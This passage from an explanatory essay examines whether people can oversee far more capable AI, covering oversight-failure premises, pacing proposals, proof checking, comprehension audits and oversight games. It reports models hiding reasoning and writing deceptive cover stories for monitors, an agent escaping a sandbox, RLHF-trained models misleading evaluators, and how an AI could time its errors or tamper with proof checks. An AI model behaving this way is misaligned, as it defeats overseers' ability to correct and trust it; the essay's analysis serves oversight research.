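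Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make a similar attack on generality in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are specialists in what mattered for survival and feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had replied to this argument much as Deutsch might, saying that a brain can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

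The fraction is tiny, but it would be tiny for any mind. Most of the possible rules for sorting black-and-white pictures of 17 by 17 dots into two groups have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store the answer for every picture. That takes about 10⁸⁷ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no brain or computer could hold such a rule. No mind is therefore general in an absolute sense, but it doesn't follow that a stronger mind could understand useful things that we can't.

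Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. Speed of learning is a matter of degree, but a difference of kind could appear in range if some system learned a task that people could not learn with any amount of time, explanation or help.

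## The argument from a large ability gap to failed oversight

People will have to supervise very able AI systems whether those systems differ from us in kind or only in degree. A large gap doesn't make this impossible by itself, since even a restaurant owner who can't cook notices when customers stop coming back. The argument that oversight will fail needs four premises:

1. The capability gap will be large.
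2. The system's advantage will extend to the skills on which oversight depends, such as explaining, persuading and spotting errors.
3. The system will sometimes have reason to exploit its overseer's mistakes.
4. Overseers will not be able to make up the difference with time, numbers, access or tools.

The conclusion is that there will be a large oversight gap, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*'s term for a shortfall in oversight. This gap can shrink while the capability gap grows. A more able system may make fewer errors and so need less oversight, and automating routine work may leave researchers more time for checking. But automation produces more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find errors in it.

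Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give a 41 percent chance that all four are true. Oversight could still fail in other ways, for instance if a company skips it to save money.

### The size of the gap and proposals to limit it

In late 2026 the gap depends heavily on the task. Claude was crucial to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its strongest public version still falls short of a competent freelancer on most projects. In AI research the gap is changing quickly. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that in a test of speeding up the code for training a small model, Claude made it 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. By September Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

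The companies' own staff face the largest gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of how worried employees are than of how large the gap is.

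Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the gap's growth. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

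A wait has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if it becomes very fast. Suppose that each model can only be built with help from the one before, so that no work on the next model happens during the wait. The number of new models a year would then be:

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
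| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would limit improvement to about four rounds a year, however fast the research became. The effect would be smaller in practice, because companies would keep working with their older models during the wait. The wait also wouldn't limit how much models improve in each round, so it can't cap the ability gap. People won't become noticeably more able in 90 days, though they can use the time to test the new model and improve their tools.

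OpenAI has proposed limiting the gap itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ask AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure. But language models have been better than people at predicting text for years, and the score doesn't show how good a model is at deceiving anyone. Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no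 limits.

Both proposals come from companies that would have to obey the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

### Four cases

An AI system could be far better than people at mathematics without being better at misleading them. Premise 2 therefore doesn't follow from premise 1, but the way companies train AI makes it more likely to be true. Much of this training rewards answers that a grader approves of, so a model can earn more reward by doing better work or by getting better at winning approval. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that earlier work with OpenAI showed models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over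 users' instructions as such training continues.

Better explanations could also help an overseer. Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A system makes errors easier to detect when it points out the weakest step in its own argument, but it could use the same skill to write around that step so smoothly that the overseer doesn't examine it.

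Whether a task ceiling protects the overseer depends on whether the system is cooperative or adversarial. A cooperative system tries to do what its overseer wants and is honest about its doubts, while an adversarial one tries to get something past the overseer.

| | Cooperative system | Adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a ceiling near the human level | The overseer can judge the work much as a colleague would | The work looks ordinary, but the system chooses when to get it wrong |
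| Task without a ceiling | The overseer relies on explanations that are honest but may be hard to follow | The overseer can neither follow the work nor trust the explanation |

Election forecasting may have a performance ceiling near the human level. A cooperative AI forecaster's mistakes will be ordinary ones that a good human forecaster can discuss with it.

An AI system can mislead its overseer even if it is no better at forecasting than they are. Suppose it wants to hide how likely certain events are, and says 60 percent when the true probability is 70 percent. Two good forecasters can easily differ by ten percentage points, so the overseer's disagreement wouldn't prove that the forecast was dishonest. They would have to compare the forecasts with what happened, and would need about 180 such forecasts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. If the system understates the probability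 in only one in ten of its 60 percent forecasts, and the overseer doesn't know which, they would need about 19,000 in total. A single false forecast before an important decision would be impossible to detect this way.

A ceiling protects the overseer only if oversight has one too, meaning that a competent overseer can recognise every harmful output, however intelligent the AI that produced it. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the right moves can check each one, so even a superintelligence could not make a losing move unnoticed. Some tasks without a ceiling are also easy to check, such as finding proofs, which a computer can verify.

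Skill at researching new AI systems may have no ceiling near the human level. A cooperative AI researcher might propose a training method and explain it honestly to an overseer who understands half of the explanation. Both might overlook a mistake, or the overseer might get used to approving things they don't understand. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's post, which makes the similar point that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. An adversarial AI researcher could hide a flaw in the half of the explanation that the overseer doesn't follow.

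The overseer usually can't tell from a system's work whether it is adversarial, because an adversarial system has a strong incentive to behave well when someone is likely to check.

### When the expert has other interests

Economists have studied a similar problem among people. A principal, such as a patient, relies on an agent, such as a surgeon, who knows more and whose interests may differ. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend one that the patient doesn't need, and the patient can't easily tell. Even a well-meaning surgeon may come to believe that more patients need surgery.

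Premise 3 is also modest, since it requires only that the system sometimes gains from its overseer's mistakes. This already happens when training rewards work that merely looks good. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, for example, the models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive cover story for the people monitoring them. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Premise 3 is the best supported of the four, though these cases do not show that any model has a lasting aim of its own.

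Principals manage to supervise more knowledgeable agents in several ways, and each works differently with AI.

**Incentives.** Company boards often pay executives partly in shares, so that they gain when the owners do. Principals can also punish misconduct. If an agent would gain *g* from misconduct and lose *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*, then misconduct does not pay as long as

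*p* × *L* > *g*

A principal who catches half of all misconduct needs a penalty of more than twice the gain to deter it. One who catches 1 case in 1,000 needs a penalty of more than 1,000 times the gain. As the capability gap grows and the chance of detection, *p*, falls, the required penalty soon exceeds anything the agent has to lose. It is also unclear what an AI system has to lose. Shutting it down is a penalty only if shutdown would frustrate its goals, and in that case it also has a reason to resist.

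Unlike boards, developers can use training to change what a system aims at. If this works, the system has less reason to misbehave, and penalties matter less. But training relies on rewards, and people who set rewards make mistakes. Executives with share-based pay have sometimes manipulated their company's accounts to raise the share price, and AI models similarly find ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

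**Reputation.** A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can ask how earlier patients fared. This works partly because surgeons expect to practise for decades. Many copies of an AI model share one record, so misconduct by one is evidence about all of them, and developers can collect a long record quickly. But a new model may replace the old one within months, and good behaviour on small tasks is weak evidence of what a system would do with a rare chance to gain a great deal.

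If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4 percent. If they miss the same errors, they still miss 20 percent. Two copies of one AI model are closer to missing the same errors than to making independent mistakes, so overseers should prefer a second reviewer trained by a different company on different data. Reviewers' interests also need to be independent of the party they review. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron.

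Courts often assess an expert's method instead of redoing the work. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it and how often it gives wrong answers. An overseer can ask the same questions about an AI system. But the measured error rate may be too low, because an AI model, unlike a DNA test, might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

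**Liability.** A patient can sue a negligent surgeon. Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but thinks liability is not enough on its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability affects the company, not the model, so it can give the company a reason to pay for better oversight. It works less well when a disaster is so large that no company could pay for the damage, or when nobody can work out what the system did wrong.

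These methods suggest that a gap in knowledge is manageable when the agent has something to lose, the principal can see results, and other experts can check the work. They don't show that a much larger gap would be manageable too. A surgeon knows far more about surgery than a patient does, but is usually no better at lying, and another surgeon can look at the scans.

### Time, numbers, access and tools

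The time test in the previous section suggests that extra time helps an overseer who would eventually understand the work, but a fast system keeps producing more work while the overseer reads. Overseers can respond by checking a random sample. If they check 10 percent of a system's outputs and recognise every problem they see, they have a 99.5 percent chance of catching a system that misbehaves 50 times, but only a 10 percent chance of catching one that misbehaves once. Sampling is therefore likely to catch frequent misbehaviour but miss a single act of sabotage.

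More overseers can help by looking at different things. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI tool's report on one patient, a developer checks whether the tool is gradually becoming less accurate, and a compliance officer can order it to be retrained. The developer may notice a pattern that no radiologist would see in a single scan. But as in the crowds' chess games, having more overseers doesn't help if none of them recognises the error, or if those who do can't convince the rest.

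The largest advantage overseers of AI have over other principals is access. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that AI systems produce detailed logs and written reasoning, and that developers can record the systems' internal activity. Developers can also watch a system all the time, which would be impractical with a human expert and unacceptable to most. They can test the same model in thousands of invented situations.

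Outside evaluators have had much less access. Until recently they often tested only a finished model shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught incidents like the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Six Apollo staff will now spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind such attempts. This is far better access, but six people can examine only a small part of what happens in a company that size.

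Premise 4 is hardest to judge for tools. An AI monitor can read everything another AI writes and doesn't get tired. If it is as able as the system it watches, it may close much of the gap, but then somebody has to check that the monitor is trustworthy. A weaker monitor that people already trust is still less able than the system it watches, and experiments can measure how often it fails. Hobbhahn warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse, and Mills's sources say that the newest models show less of their reasoning. If they are right, overseers can't count on keeping the access they have today.

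### Whether to hand over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. The dispute was already growing by 25 November, when Axios published another report on it, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to the report, some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems.

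Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so would be irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

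Other leaders reject a handover because they think people should decide their own future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry accept a handover they don't want because they share a feeling that it is inevitable. He calls this a "silent consensus", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

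Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, even if it would do so more efficiently, and compares the idea to old arguments for autocracy. But he thinks letting AI complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often clearly desirable. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the blogger Connor Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

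The executives agree in principle that people should stay in control, but they haven't settled what control means when people can't judge the decisions they approve. The comparison with cars is weakest here. Anyone can count crashes without understanding how a car drives, and there are enough trips to show quickly whether it is safe. An AI's economic policy might take 20 years to show its effects, and people would still disagree about whether those effects were good. A government that approved every such policy because it couldn't find fault with any of them would keep its authority but provide little oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn of this "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

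The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control through AI monitoring, and to use well-behaved AI systems to stay ahead of dangerous ones. Barak expects this to fail at the current pace of development. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know of a good way to set or enforce one.

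## Checking work that the overseer could not have done

People can often judge work they could not have done. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute or two. How well people can supervise AI systems much more able than they are depends partly on how much of those systems' work is also easy to check.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. To find them, we can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but the first prime that divides it evenly is the 24th, 89. To check the answer, we only need to multiply 89 by 97.

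The difference grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 125-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about 15,600 one-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in less than a thousandth of a second. In 2020, researchers split RSA-250, a 250-digit number, into its two 125-digit prime factors. The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

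NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a van can visit 50 given addresses in under 100 kilometres. If it can, the proof is a route, which anyone can check by adding up the distances. Finding the route may be far harder, and most computer scientists believe that no method can answer all NP questions quickly.

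The definition covers only "yes" answers. Showing that no route is short enough requires ruling out every route, and there is probably no short way to prove this in general. Overseers face the same imbalance. An AI that finds a bug in a program can show them an input that makes the program crash, but an AI that reports no bugs has nothing similar to show, so the overseer can't tell whether the program is sound or the AI missed or hid a bug. Debate between AI models is partly an attempt to address this problem, because it gives one model a reason to look for flaws in another's work.

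### Work that is hard to check

Tests can miss a fault that rarely appears. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A computer that tested a billion inputs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Someone reading the code might notice the condition, but a skilled programmer could spread it over many harmless-looking lines.

The overseer of a strategic decision sees only one outcome. If a company follows an AI's plan and its profits rise by 10 percent, nobody knows what another plan would have achieved. The outcome may also come years later, after the company has made many other decisions that depend on the first. An overseer could learn something from 100 similar decisions, but few companies face the same strategic choice that often.

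Research judgement is difficult to check because experts disagree. In the TASTE study, researchers agreed with each other 77 percent of the time about which of two proposals was better. Even if every pair had a right answer, and assuming the researchers' mistakes were independent, a typical researcher would have chosen the worse proposal about 13 percent of the time.

Sometimes the hard part is knowing what to check for. Suppose someone orders a program that sorts a list of names, and checks only that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The buyer also needs to check that the output contains exactly the same names as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody can write a complete list of conditions for good medical advice or a fair tax law.

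### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, AI has produced results beyond what the best people had achieved, and people can often check those results very reliably. Once a person or an AI has written a proof in Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few basic assumptions (axioms). The kernel applies the same rules however able or dishonest the proof's author is.

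Human checking is much less reliable. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians examined it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, as Anthropic recounts. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

Mathematicians had relied for decades on another famous proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose proof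 was wrong, according to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took a different route to the same theorem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless author might state it for all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

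That mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof that covered only a case Fermat himself had proved in the 17th century.

The amount of code a person has to read to rule out such mistakes varies enormously:

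| Theorem | Lean code written for the proof | New code needed to understand the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 1 line |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people at Anthropic wrote the theorem's one-line statement and Claude wrote everything else. The statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully, so an odd definition in Claude's 13 million lines can't change what the theorem means. The classification of finite simple groups is different because its statement has to define every group on the list, and Mathlib still lacks most of the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups.

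Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of these groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the statement would be false. But the proof rules out only mistakes that make the statement false. If a definition were loose enough to cover other groups too, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still pass.

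AI may make this kind of mistake more often than people do. Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions and statements are more likely to miss their intended meaning, while people tend to notice quickly when this happens. Authors can also attach Lean code that doesn't cover their main claim. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the results it published in October, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

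An adversarial AI might also attack the check itself. Testa notes that it could exploit Lean's flexibility to bypass the kernel, or tamper with the files the check produces. Overseers should therefore run the check themselves, with tools the AI can't change. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform where Claude had worked, and built them into a single project. They used one independent tool to confirm that the final statement was the intended one, and another to recheck every step with a separately written kernel. A second kernel is useful because Lean's own kernel has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof.

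Buzzard refused to vouch for the proof until he too could compile it. His own computer ran out of memory, but he succeeded after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores. A full build takes almost six hours on such a machine, far less time than mathematicians would need to read the code.

Claude's agents also reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. If both had missed the error, the agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but Lean would have rejected any proof of it. Most fields have no equivalent of Lean's proof checker, so an error that gets past every reviewer stays in the finished work.

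### The cryptographers' review

In November 2026, cryptographers had to judge the practical importance of an AI's mathematical results about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography is a leading candidate to replace today's encryption, which large quantum computers could break. Anthropic sent the results, which an unreleased Claude model had found, to several cryptographers on 16 November. They published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later.

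The main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems with extra structure, the type behind the new American encryption standards. The Record reported that Lean had checked the proofs, so the cryptographers could concentrate on what the results meant. They concluded that the attack doesn't threaten the standards at present, because it needs vastly more computing than known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. But if engineers made the systems larger in a certain way, security against quantum attacks would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

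To see how both can be true, suppose that the old attack on a system of size *n* takes 2*ⁿ* steps and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ *n*)²) steps.

| Size of the system | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |

The new attack is far slower than the old one at size 256 and much better at 4,096, though even there it is far from practical.

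How much computation the attack takes today is a fairly clear technical question. Users also need to know whether somebody will soon improve the attack enough to break real systems, which no proof can establish. The cryptographers expect improvements, but don't know whether these will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. They recommend continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods that depend on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken part quickly. This is sensible advice for overseers who can verify a result but can't predict what will follow from it.

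Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Outsiders can't check a failed search step by step, as they can a successful attack. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. When an AI makes those attempts, that trust depends on the AI trying hard and reporting what it finds.

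The same statement disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. They told the US government but have not published the details, so the public can't check the claim directly. There is some indirect evidence for it, since both companies now plan to replace the encryption in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

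### Knowing that a result is right, and understanding it

A person can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. When Anthropic's staff asked Claude to assess the proof, it listed "not readable as mathematics" among the drawbacks. The published version has no comments because the agents' notes had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, one in another file. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard said the work tells us nothing about mathematics, though he also called it an extraordinary achievement in formalisation.

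Little is lost in this case, because mathematicians can already read Wiles's argument. With a new theorem, they may have only the machine-checked proof. Computational Complexity describes researchers using Lean to establish that they were first, before writing up their result so that others can follow it. Axiom has human mathematicians add an academic explanation to its AI's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Anthropic also thinks a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand.

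An overseer can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof, but they need to understand the proof when they want to apply the result. For example, a proof that an encryption method is secure might assume that attackers can't measure how long each calculation takes. Attackers often can, so a product that uses the method could be insecure even if the proof is flawless. An overseer who understands the proof will know to ask about timing, which they might miss if they knew only that Lean had accepted it.

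The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are trying to make authors understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the conference's programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

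The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. Requiring authors to put their names on their submissions gives them something to lose. The video is a weaker safeguard, because an author can read out an AI-written explanation and nobody can interrupt with questions. It may still help reviewers understand a paper faster if the author explains it well.

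### How well people evaluate AI's work

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure how well people do outside their own field. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which guessing would score 25 percent. Other experts in the same field got 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent right, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

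These people couldn't have reliably checked an AI's answers either. But the questions were unusually hard for outsiders, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that experts could answer and others could not. The participants also had to find the answers themselves, without an AI's explanation to examine. Leading AI models have since outperformed the experts on these questions, so the test is no longer hard for AI.

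An explanation can also mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models to win approval, then had people judge their answers within three to ten minutes. The training raised approval but did not make the models better at the tasks. After it, evaluators accepted incorrect answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text and 18 points more often on programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

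In a simplified version, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right both before and after training. Evaluators approve 45 of the right answers each time, but the number of wrong answers they approve rises from 20 before training to 32 after.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 20 | 65 | 69% |
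| After training | 45 | 32 | 77 | 58% |

A developer who looked only at approval would see an improvement from 65 to 77, while a user who relied on approved answers would be wrong more often.

Wen and colleagues used much weaker models than today's, and their evaluators would probably have caught more errors with more time. But nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The misleading answers came from rewarding the models for approval, which is still a common way to train AI.

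More recent experiments have tested whether using AI weakens the skills people need to check it. Kosmyna and colleagues found in 2025 that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they had written. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they scored 50 percent on a later quiz of skills such as reading code and finding errors in it, compared with 67 percent for the others. These developers were new to the library, however, and an experienced developer may lose less by using an assistant.

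In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed code changes at 224 organisations that publish AI software openly, covering at least 54,000 accepted changes in each three-month period. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes.

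Most of this decline probably comes from the growing volume of code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the number of comments per line would have fallen to about 35 percent of its earlier level. So reviewers may be working as hard as before, even though each line gets less attention.

People also still looked at most changes. Somebody other than the author still reviewed about 80 percent of changes without signs of AI use, but the share fell below 30 percent for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes automatically. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because good code needs fewer of them. The study covers only public projects, and the leading AI companies may review their internal code differently.

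### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. Existing measures of automation don't show whether they do. For example, Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude "leads", but its definition requires a person only to supervise and approve the work, not to understand it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has said he barely looks at raw code any more.

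In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it in advance, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a doctoral oral exam. These people have to explain how the work is designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. No one person has to know everything, but someone on the team has to be able to explain each important part.

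The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would not be punished, so they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

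Auditors can examine only a small sample. If they choose work at random, the number of audits they need depends on how much of it would fail:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits every three months would therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding. To find rarer failures, auditors would need other clues about where to look.

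No AI company has tried the idea yet, so nobody knows whether different auditors would give the same work the same grade. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that qualified auditors are few and that most depend on AI companies for access, which makes it harder for them to announce a failure. Companies in a race might gradually weaken the standard. Nuclear plant operators must already pass examinations before they can work, but they operate machines whose principles engineers understand well.

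This difference limits what an audit can test. Contributors don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain this. A team could therefore pass the audit by explaining every step of a training method, even if the resulting model had learned to deceive its overseers.

Contributors may also have learned about their work from an AI. If the AI gave them a clear but false explanation, they could repeat it sincerely and answer follow-up questions well. The auditors might notice the error, but they too may use AI to study the work beforehand. An audit is therefore better at finding contributors who have stopped paying attention than those whom an AI has misled.

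Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. If they are right, audits address the more urgent problem, because a team that has fallen behind can pause and catch up. If AI's work does exceed expert understanding, a pause won't be enough. Honest auditors would have to fail most of the work, and companies would have to give up that work or lower the standard.

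## How oversight fares in experiments as the gap widens

Once experts can no longer follow an AI system's work, overseers need methods that succeed even though the system is more capable than they are. Researchers test such methods by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, which lets them vary the capability gap and count how often the overseer fails.

### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues carried out the most direct study of this kind. In their games, each model plays both the overseer and the opponent trying to get something past the overseer, and gets a separate Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating, taken from the same chatbot ranking they had used for the counting game. A 400-point gap on that ranking means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

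In their theory, skill in either role follows the same two-plateau curve as in the counting game, so a widening gap stops hurting the overseer once the other side has reached its upper plateau. Their projections for real oversight games are less hopeful because they assume that neither side has reached a plateau.

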